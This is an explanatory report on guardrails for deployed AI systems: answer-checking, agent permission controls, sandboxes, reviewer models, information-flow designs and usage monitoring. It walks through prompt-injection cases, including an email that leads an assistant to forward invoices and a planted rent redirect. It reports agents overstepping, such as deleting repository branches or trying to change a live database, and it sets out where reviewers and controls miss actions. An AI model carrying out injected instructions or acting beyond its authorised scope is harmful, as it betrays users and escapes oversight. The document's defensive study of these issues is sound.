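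Kocoń and colleagues make two broader claims that their evidence doesn't fully support. They write that Guard cuts unsafe responses by an order of magnitude, but the results table has no figures for the models without Guard. They also write that masking data first guarantees compliance with the EU's data protection law and AI Act. Masking can't guarantee this, because the detector can miss names and both laws cover much more than masking.

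### Checking an answer against its documents

These filters can't detect false answers, such as a wrong statement about refunds. When an assistant works from retrieved documents, a groundedness check tests whether the documents support its answer. The software splits the answer into separate claims, and a model compares each claim with the retrieved passages and classifies it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The application can then remove an unsupported claim, ask for a new answer or add a warning.

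An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, tested several such checks on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. Most of the researchers work for Amazon Web Services, which sells a competing method. They made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. MiniCheck, one of the groundedness checks, approved 35% of the wrong answers. Another, FACTS Grounding, approved 49% when it checked each response as a whole and 15% when it checked piece by piece. Checking piece by piece also led it to reject 29% of correct answers, compared with 12% when it checked whole responses.

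Missing conditions are hard to detect because every sentence in the answer may have support in a source document. For example, one page might promise refunds within 30 days while another excludes sale items. An assistant that repeats the promise to someone who bought a sale item quotes the first page accurately but misleads the customer. A groundedness check also can't detect that a source document is out of date.

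### A refund rule in logic

AWS instead translates the rules and the answer into formal logic. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), it advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow a company's rules.

Suppose a shop gives refunds on items that customers return within 30 days of delivery, with one exception: faulty items qualify at any time. Before the assistant goes live, language models read the policy document and extract variables and rules from it. Let *d* be the number of days since delivery, *F* mean that the item is faulty and *R* mean that a refund is due. The rules are:

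- if d ≤ 30, then R
- if F, then R
- if d > 30 and not F, then not R

People tend to leave the last rule implied, so it may not appear in the document. Without it, the software could never prove that a refund was not due.

A customer writes that her kettle arrived 40 days ago and asks whether she can have a refund. The assistant says yes. Language models translate the question into a premise, d = 40, and the answer into a claim, R. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then searches for a case that fits the rules and the premise but makes the claim false. It finds one, in which the kettle is not faulty. It also finds a case in which the claim is true because the kettle is faulty. The result is "satisfiable", meaning that the answer could be right or wrong, so the assistant should ask whether the kettle is faulty.

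If the customer replies that the kettle has never worked, the premises become d = 40 and F. The second rule then forces R to be true, so the solver can't find a case where the claim is false, and it returns "valid". If the kettle works and she has only changed her mind, the third rule forces R to be false and the solver returns "invalid".

In general, write M for the rules, P for the premises and C for the claim. Provided that the premises are consistent with the rules, the answer is valid when

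M and P and not C

has no solution. This covers every possible combination of values, which no amount of testing with examples could do. But the proof is conditional. The answer follows from the policy only if M correctly represents the policy, and P and C correctly represent the conversation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* makes the same distinction, describing the solver's step as mathematically sound and warning that the translation may contain errors.

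### What depends on the translation

If the language models had missed the exception for faulty items, the rules would allow refunds up to day 30 and forbid them afterwards. If the assistant then told the owner of the broken kettle that she was owed nothing, the solver would prove this false answer "valid".

An and colleagues ran into a similar problem with Ryanair's refund policy. The document began with a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and listed exceptions later. The extracted rule ignored those exceptions. One test exposed the mistake because the rule conflicted with another that granted refunds to passengers denied boarding, and the software returned "impossible" and identified both rules. If the extraction had dropped the exception altogether, there would have been no conflict to reveal the mistake.

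A model can also make mistakes when translating the conversation into logic. If the customer mentions that she ordered the kettle five weeks ago, a model might set d to 35 even though delivery was only 28 days ago. AWS has several models translate each message separately and uses the solver to compare their versions. In the setup that An and colleagues describe, all three models must agree by default. This catches a mistake made by one model, but not one that all three make. *PL-Guard* (2026) also turns a written policy into rules, but in a logic language where facts can have probabilities. A 70% chance that the kettle is faulty could then become a 70% chance that a refund is due.

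The proof covers only what the variables can express. If the assistant also promises free return postage and no variable represents postage, the check does not cover that promise. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who asks to submit homework late with a fake doctor's note. The check might approve the request if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

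Translations into formal languages often look right but have the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work on a language for planning problems in which over 96% of translations had correct syntax but only 25% to 34% had the correct meaning. Newer models may well do better. The survey also notes that checking a translation's meaning automatically is circular, because it requires a correct formal version to compare the translation with.

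In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check whether a rule has been formalised faithfully. They translate the formal rule back into plain language, formalise it again and use a solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Agreement is evidence that the translation is faithful, though not proof.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested a related check on rules about who may access which data. A language model compared the rules with their source sentences and found 94.6% of 650 deliberately inserted errors. But the most common error in real output was a permission or duty that the extraction had failed to record as a rule, which left the model with nothing to compare. A dropped refund exception could be missed in the same way. A safer check starts from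 the document and looks for the rule that represents each requirement, which *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls coverage. AWS's service produces a coverage score automatically, but someone who knows the policy still needs to read the rules.

### How the logic check performed

An and colleagues tested the AWS service on the same 563 answers, three times each, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand.

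| Check tested by An and colleagues | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| AWS, two of three agree | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| AWS, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, piece by piece | 15.2% | 70.6% |

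The strictest AWS setting approved very few wrong answers, but it failed to approve 85% of the correct ones. One translation and three unanimous judges gave similar results, which suggests that much of the benefit came from caution rather than from the logic.

The researchers emphasise a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all decisions. A check that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. About one in 18 of the answers the service approved was wrong. The service recognised only about one in seven correct answers in this test, but AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which a buyer could easily take to mean that the service recognises nearly all of them.

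Human review of the rules improved the results in the Ryanair study. The service at first approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After several hours of corrections, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, although about two-thirds of the test cases had been available during the review. Rejected answers can also be revised. In a test on policies from six businesses, a language model revised rejected answers using the solver's feedback, and the share of answers judged valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. However, the same service judged the revised answers, so this isn't independent evidence that they were right.

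The check took 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is a long wait in a live chat. It works only in English and on complete responses, and it reports its findings without blocking anything, so the deployer has to program what happens next. It probably suits questions that have clear written rules and where mistakes are serious, such as eligibility for a loan, provided that staff can handle the answers it doesn't approve. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that AWS has since applied automated reasoning to agents' tool calls in a service called Greenlight. A tool call already contains its amounts and destinations in a fixed format, which should leave less to translate, although a language model still drafts the rules.

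## Limits on what AI agents may do

Screening text addresses only part of the danger once a system can act. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) lists as one agent failure a chain of tool calls that each look harmless, such as reading sensitive data, sending it outside and then erasing the traces. An agent can also pick up a prompt injection from any email, web page or file it reads.

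Suppose an office manager asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and send the summary to her boss. One message, from someone outside the company, contains a request to forward last quarter's invoices to an external address. If the model follows the request, it searches the mailbox, opens the invoices and sends an email, and each of those steps might be legitimate in another task. The outgoing email is polite and breaks no content rule. A classifier might flag the incoming message, but genuine suppliers ask for copies of invoices in much the same words.

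Agents also overstep when no one is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which the company's coding agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and tried to change a live database.

### Least privilege

The firmest control is to withhold a power. Under the principle of least privilege, which dates from 1975, a component holds only the rights its job needs. A deployer could give the email assistant a credential for reading mail and saving drafts but not for sending. The mail server would then reject any attempt to forward the invoices, whatever the model produced, so the control does not depend on a detector's accuracy. However, the office manager would have to send the summary herself.

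Credentials are often too coarse to separate good actions from bad ones. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a landlord's letter and updates a standing rent payment. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the letter to redirect a different payment, the agent can carry it out with the same tool. The paper's tests draw on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. Even a list of permitted tools tailored to each task would have allowed the calls needed for 99 of 609 attacks.

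### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits the files, programs and network addresses that an agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, starts with network access off and can typically access only the current workspace.

Sandboxing suits coding better than email. A sandbox could stop the assistant from uploading the invoices to an unknown website, but the assistant needs the mail server to do its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can make the assistant send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

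Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's engineers found that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Frustrated users may then switch the sandbox off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had let Codex run any command starting with "python" outside the sandbox, a rule that permits almost anything.

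### Rules for each tool call

A more selective control checks every tool call against written rules before it runs. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, describes the usual arrangement. Software intercepts the call and sends a description of it to a policy decision point, a service that answers "allow" or "deny" and records the decision. The rules can cover:

- who is calling, and whether their credential is still valid
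- which tools that role may use
- limits on arguments, such as at most 100 search results
- where the call goes, such as an approved list of addresses
- how often the agent makes calls
- on whose behalf the agent is acting

A rule for the email assistant might allow attachments to go only to colleagues and approved suppliers. The decision point receives the tool name, the recipient and the attachments, and denies the call because the recipient is on neither list. This works without detecting the injection that caused the request. But the rule would also stop the office manager from sending invoices to a new accountant until someone updated the list.

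A deployer can start in "observe" mode, which records decisions without blocking anything, and switch to "enforce" once the rules seem right. The deployer must also choose whether the system refuses a call (fails closed) or lets it through, usually with an alert (fails open), when the decision point is unavailable. In Oathpost, a system Shaw built and tested, enforced rules fail open by default, which a deployer could easily overlook.

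Guardrails can intercept an agent's actions in the agent's own code, in a gateway in front of its tools, in a network proxy, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. Shaw sent the same cases through all four and got matching decisions in all 1,865 comparisons. Separately, for a few unusual inputs, the hook never queried the decision point. Median delays ranged from 40 to 92 milliseconds on a laptop, which is short compared with the time a model takes to respond.

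Progent, a research system, has a language model write the rules on what an agent may do for each task and revise them as results come in. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, using rules written by Claude Sonnet 5 did not reduce the number of tasks completed, but the rules were sometimes too loose. In the rent example, they would have allowed a payment of 12,000 instead of the correct 1,200.

### Human approval

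When rules can't settle whether to allow an action, the software can pause and ask a person. The office manager would probably refuse if the request showed her an unfamiliar address and three attached invoices. A bare "Allow this action?" would not give her enough information to decide, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found prompts with that little context in commercial products.

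People also stop reading prompts when they see too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own work was at stake. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces human approval. Still, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

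*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a long script.

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic says that letting actions inside a sandbox run without permission cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. Another way is to ask users to approve whole plans. Users reject 39% of plans, although this may be because they have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a command. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes tying each approval to the exact effect shown, so that approving one recipient would not authorise another. In tests with simulated approvers, this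 method needed only 0.75 prompts per AgentDojo task and blocked no legitimate work. But attacks that flooded the approver with requests succeeded about half the time, even with limits on the number of prompts.

### A second model as reviewer

A deployer can instead have another model review proposed actions. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) summarises three designs. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a detector for attempts to bypass safeguards, a check that the agent is still pursuing its stated goal, and a scan of the code the agent writes. GuardAgent turns a safety request into code that checks another agent's actions. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and applies them to sequences of actions, so it could in principle flag the combination of searching for invoices, opening them and emailing an outsider.

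Claude Code's "auto mode" is a commercial version. Its reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's explanations. In the email assistant example, it would compare the request to "summarise the morning's messages" with a call sending invoices to a stranger, and should block the call. Because the reviewer doesn't see the injected text or the agent's explanations, neither can persuade it to allow the call. But it also can't tell where the agent found a particular name or address.

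The review is a two-step cascade, with a quick first check that errs towards blocking. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first step alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, and the two together had 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

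In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, got much worse results from a different kind of test. They gave three coding agents routine jobs, such as clearing out old files, and recorded the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The reviewers approved most of them:

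| Reviewer tested by Yang and colleagues | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 19 of 52 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 12 of 116 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 15 of 49 |

The two sets of results are compatible. The paid testers' commands were obviously dangerous, whereas 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions here broke rules that the reviewer could not see in the request or the tools' output, such as a rule against deleting a colleague's files. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of the unauthorised actions and blocked fewer authorised ones. The agents also proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs. Stating the scope of a job therefore seems to help more than using a stronger reviewer, which brought no consistent improvement.

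Reviewers can also judge an action by its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox first and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. In one case, Claude Code's auto mode had allowed a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the report made the damage obvious. With the report, the median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it.

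### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

A reviewing model can misjudge a request, so some researchers have redesigned the agent to keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a planning model reads the user's request but never the emails. It writes a short program to fetch the morning's messages, have them summarised and send the result to the boss. A second, quarantined model reads the messages and writes the summary, but it can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security policy before every tool call. The outsider's message can't add a step that forwards invoices, because the planning model never reads it.

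*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a summary of both.

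FIDES can then apply two rules before a tool call:

1. A consequential action may run only if trusted data alone led to it.
2. If S is the set of people who may read the data and R the set of recipients, the agent may send the data only if R ⊆ S.

The outsider's email is untrusted, so FIDES stores its text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the planner opens the variable, everything it does next counts as untrusted, and the first rule blocks the forwarding. The second rule also blocks it because the outsider isn't authorised to read the invoices. If applied strictly, the second rule would also stop the summary from reaching a boss who hadn't received the original emails. A deployer can waive the second rule for actions based on trusted data, on the assumption that the user intended them.

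Some tasks depend on what an email contains, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if someone has asked for one. For these, FIDES can have a quarantined model read the email and answer only "yes" or "no". The policy can let the planner act on that answer because a single bit has little room for a malicious instruction.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that confidential data cannot flow directly to a place where unauthorised people can read it. It holds however an attacker words an injection, provided the labels and policies are right. It doesn't cover what an observer might infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. The design also doesn't stop text in an email from distorting that email's summary, for instance by causing the quarantined model to return an empty summary.

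In tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an agent without these checks, and none succeeded against FIDES, which uses them. But the average share of harmless tasks completed across AgentDojo's four environments fell from 84% to 50%. A basic agent with the same checks completed only 42%, so hiding untrusted data in variables, as FIDES does, recovered some of the loss. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered more.

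Estimates of how many tasks agents complete with CaMeL vary widely. Sharma and colleagues found that task completion fell from 87% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 77% to 73% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed just 30% of harmless tasks. *CapLite* (2026), which also proposes a rival, reports that CaMeL used 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent.

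Part of the loss may shrink as models improve and tools come with better documentation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output in advance, because its planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen. Other losses are harder to avoid. A user who asks an agent to read a bill and pay it wants an outside document to determine the payment, which these designs prevent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that four independent systems all struggled with cases like this, and concludes that tracking data cannot resolve them. A deployer could send such payments to a person for approval.

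The table compares five controls on the same AgentDojo tasks. "Unneeded access" is the share of calls not required by the task that a control would still allow, with more harmful calls given more weight. A reversible read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment has a weight of 27. AC4A uses a model to write an access policy for each task, and Permission Assistant uses a model to predict whether the user would approve each call.

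| Control tested by Sharma and colleagues, using Claude Sonnet 5 | Unneeded access left open | Attacks whose calls it would allow | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8% | 25 of 609 | 86% | 74% |
| CaMeL | 9% | 16 of 609 | 87% | 65% |
| Progent | 10% | 34 of 609 | 88% | 88% |
| AC4A | 11% | 46 of 609 | 86% | 51% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30% | 74 of 581 | 92% | 89% |

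An allowed call becomes a successful attack only if the agent also proposes it, which CaMeL's planner is designed to prevent. Auto mode looks worst partly because it is designed to stop destructive actions rather than every unnecessary one. Progent and AC4A left similar amounts of access open, but agents completed far fewer tasks under AC4A, so making an agent less useful doesn't always make it more secure.

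### What current products include

The large developers mostly combine sandboxes, approval and models that review agents' actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced the same change for most Claude apps in October. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, and that files in a project can't switch it on alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

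Codex combines its sandbox with approval requests, which go to the user by default, though users can send them to a reviewing agent instead. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and rejected seven. Three of the seven rejections ended with a question to the user. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that testers had misled it into approving commands.

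Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviews they could neither inspect nor control. ChatGPT asked for approval of every action subject to a permission policy, but its browser agent did not let users set any such policies.

Cloud providers concentrate on tool calls. Besides the checkpoints in Foundry, Microsoft offers the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit and Agent 365, which routes registered tools through a gateway that enforces policy. AWS has Greenlight, its logic-based check on tool calls. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has permission modes.

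### Actions that no control checks

A control can check only the actions that reach it. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to find out how many do, and released it in November 2026. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to remote tools, direct network connections and programs that keep running after a task ends. They also defined eight designs for placing controls, from none to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

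Guardscope first examines a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then replays 15 fixed actions through an agent while a separate sensor in the kernel records what actually happens. Comparing this record with the control's log shows whether the control checked each action, the action bypassed the control, or something else, such as a network block, stopped the action. The replay uses no language model, so every run contains the same actions.

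The researchers tested two agent frameworks, Pi and OpenClaw. They used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the open-source agentgateway, Pi's own permission and policy checks, and ActPlane, which works in the kernel, as controls. By their analysis, a simple gateway reliably checks one of the 15 paths, a framework's own permission system checks five, and an ideal kernel control checks 13.

Pi's permission system combined with Microsoft's gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight of the 15 actions (53%) took effect unchecked, including writing files, starting programs and opening network connections. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions, but it missed one network message and all the tool calls. Together the two setups would apparently have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not test that combination. The email assistant should therefore have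 both a rule on the "send email" tool and a sandbox that blocks other routes out.

These percentages describe a test workload rather than normal use, and the 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths. A guardrail may also check an action and make the wrong decision about it. Buyers can still use the study to question suppliers about coverage. Most of the suppliers' products use the designs with narrower coverage.

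### Several agents together

Limits are harder to enforce when agents delegate work to each other, because one agent's instruction can look like an authorised request from a user. Claude Code therefore reviews a task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the helper agent's actions before the results go back to the main agent, in case the helper read a prompt injection while working.

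The Australian Government has commissioned two studies of multi-agent AI systems from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The first, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), identified six ways in which groups of agents can fail. These include cascading communication breakdowns, coordination failures and groupthink (Everingham, *Multi-agent AI ratcheting up adoption and risk*).

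The industry department published the second study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026. It extends the analysis to agents from different organisations and distinguishes three levels of shared governance. When one organisation runs every agent, it can change or stop the whole system. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents, and conflicting incentives can cause new failures. On the open internet there is no central authority, and failures can spread through large populations of agents. Possible failures include agents that coordinate through hidden messages, exchanges that people can no longer follow, and activity too fast for human oversight. The study is a framework for analysis and does not estimate how common these failures are.

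If the request for invoices came from another department's agent, the company could restrict both agents. If it came from a supplier's agent on a shared trading platform, the company would depend partly on the platform's rules about identity and permitted requests. If it came from an unknown agent on the internet, the company could control only what its own assistant could read and send.

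## Monitoring systems in use and responding to alerts

Filters and permission checks check one exchange or action at a time. Monitoring compares many of them, usually afterwards, and can find problems that no single exchange reveals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a large group of accounts that asked Anthropic's Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so they gave no grounds for a filter to block them. Staff noticed the pattern only after software grouped similar conversations, and they removed the accounts for coordinated abuse.

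Monitoring can also shorten the time a problem lasts, and it gives staff the evidence they need to correct the other guardrails.

### What to log

The bank's log already holds each customer's message, the documents the assistant used, its tool calls and the guardrails' decisions. To reconstruct a problem, staff also need:

- the time, the account and an identifier for the session
- the reply and the result of every tool call
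- every guardrail's score, with the policy and threshold in force
- the versions of the model and the system prompt

Logging a score is more useful than logging only "allowed", because staff can later work out what a different threshold would have done. Logging the model version helps them investigate sudden changes in behaviour. If wrong refunds start on a Tuesday, for example, they can check whether the model version also changed that day.

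The session identifier connects records from the gateway, the agent and the payment system, which may keep separate logs. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists fragmented logs and the difficulty of detecting gradual changes in performance among the barriers to monitoring. The four suppliers Ansari examined also report how many tokens each request used. A sudden jump in that figure can mean an agent is stuck in a loop or somebody has stolen the customer's access.

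### Sampling and delayed review

A live guardrail has to work quickly, but a later review can use a slower model, cover the whole conversation and take account of what happened next. People can also read some of the cases, though rarely all.

In the earlier example, the bank's guardrail received 10,000 messages a day, caught 95 of 100 violations and wrongly blocked 198 acceptable messages. The false alarms are easy to find because they make up about two-thirds of the 293 blocked messages, but the five missed violations are much harder to find among the 9,707 messages that passed. A random sample of 500 of those has only a 23% chance of including any of the five.

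The bank could instead have a slower model score all 9,707 messages overnight, then have staff read the 100 with the highest scores. Staff should also read a random sample of the rest, because the slower model may miss the same kinds of violation as the first one. To estimate the total number of misses, they count each violation they find as one divided by the chance that its message was selected. If they read one message in 50 from a group, each violation they find there counts as 50, so the estimate is very uncertain when they find only one or two.

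Anthropic used delayed scoring to check its own classifiers in late 2024. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, grouped them by subject, and looked for groups where the ratings did not match the classifiers' flags. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs, some ordinary programming questions, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role play on sensitive themes.

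The comparison uses the slower model's rating as the correct answer. In a check on 200 conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, which is good enough for finding suspicious groups but not for settling individual cases. A missed flag doesn't mean Claude gave a harmful answer, since it may have refused.

### Drift and unusual accounts

Drift is a gradual change in traffic or in the system's behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. To detect it, staff track figures such as the share of messages blocked, the number of refunds requested or the average conversation length, and compare them with a baseline.

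If a guardrail normally blocks a share *p* of *n* messages, the daily count should vary around *np* with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For the bank, this gives 293 blocked messages with a standard deviation of about 17. A day with 350 is more than three standard deviations above normal and is worth investigating. The formula assumes that messages are independent, which they aren't on payday or during an outage, so the spread of past days is a better guide once the bank has enough of them. A fall can be as worrying as a rise, because it may mean the classifier is broken.

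The same records can reveal unusual accounts. Suppose the guardrail blocks at 0.5 and one account sends 30 messages that each score a calibrated 0.1. Every message would pass, but if the risks were independent, the chance that at least one broke the policy would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The risks probably aren't independent, since a pharmacist might ask 30 questions about drug doses that all score 0.1 for the same innocent reason. A high total is therefore a reason to review the account rather than close it.

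Other signals include identical prompts from many accounts and an established customer who suddenly works at different hours on a different kind of task. A banned user may also return under a new name, which deployers can sometimes detect from payment details or devices shared with the banned account.

### Clio, which groups conversations by subject

Account checks only look for patterns that somebody has thought of. Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to find unexpected ones without having staff read large numbers of conversations. It works in five steps:

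1. A small model summarises each conversation by answering a question such as "What is the user's overall request?", leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then clusters summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A stronger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
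5. Another check by a model removes descriptions that still contain private information.

Analysts then see the descriptions arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. The third step needs both minimums because a thousand conversations from one person would still reveal that person's activity. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A model made these judgements, though it had scored 98% on a separate test of such cases.

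Clio is poor at finding rare events, such as one person planning an attack, because a single conversation doesn't form a cluster. It also can't establish what a user intended or prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Cluster descriptions can also exaggerate harm, partly because the instructions tell the model to prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

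The evidence on privacy is mixed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report that planting conversations in a local copy of Clio exposed the medical history in up to 65% of synthetic patient chats.

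These findings are compatible, because the audit assumed an outsider who works only from published results. Anthropic considers planting conversations in the live system possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues disagree and want formal guarantees, which would mathematically limit how much a published result could reveal about any one conversation. Until Clio has these guarantees, its privacy depends partly on how hard it is to plant conversations in practice.

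When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic found the keyword accounts this way. It doesn't automatically ban accounts for being in a cluster, since some of the people in it may have done nothing wrong.

### From an alert to a response

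An alert is useful only if someone has the time and authority to act on it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads the exchange with its context and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the alert, find a violation or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI aims to close an account immediately after a serious violation, and the user can appeal. The company tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

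Less serious cases call for milder responses. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing and restricted access as well as closed accounts. Bans are still very common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, so staff probably did not investigate most of them at length.

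A deployer's alerts are more often about faults than crimes. If the bank's monitoring shows a run of duplicate refunds, the engineer on duty could switch off the refund tool and let the assistant keep answering questions. She could then restore the previous model version, or suspend an account if one customer seems to be responsible. The bank needs to decide in advance who may take each of these steps, because waiting for a manager's approval at night could be expensive.

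Staff should then use the case to update the guardrails. They can add the confirmed mistakes to the classifier's labelled examples and replay logged traffic to see what a new threshold would have blocked. If two careful reviewers disagree about whether a message broke the policy, moving the threshold won't help, so someone needs to rewrite the policy. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a similar cycle, in which investigators' findings lead to changes in classifiers, policies and product safeguards.

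### Stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals broke into a business and stole an API key, the code that lets a customer's software use Claude. They used it for roughly three weeks in attacks on other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another, a single activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys.

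These periods differ from detection times because misuse can continue while investigators work out who is responsible, but they are still long compared with the attacks themselves. In one break-in, the same criminal network went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic banned accounts linked to the network, added measures to detect its return, and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. The thieves' requests appeared to come from paying customers, which probably made them harder to spot. The keys had leaked from the customers' systems, so a customer that watched its usage records might have noticed the misuse before Anthropic did. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what share of misuse it catches.

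### An alert that did not reach the police

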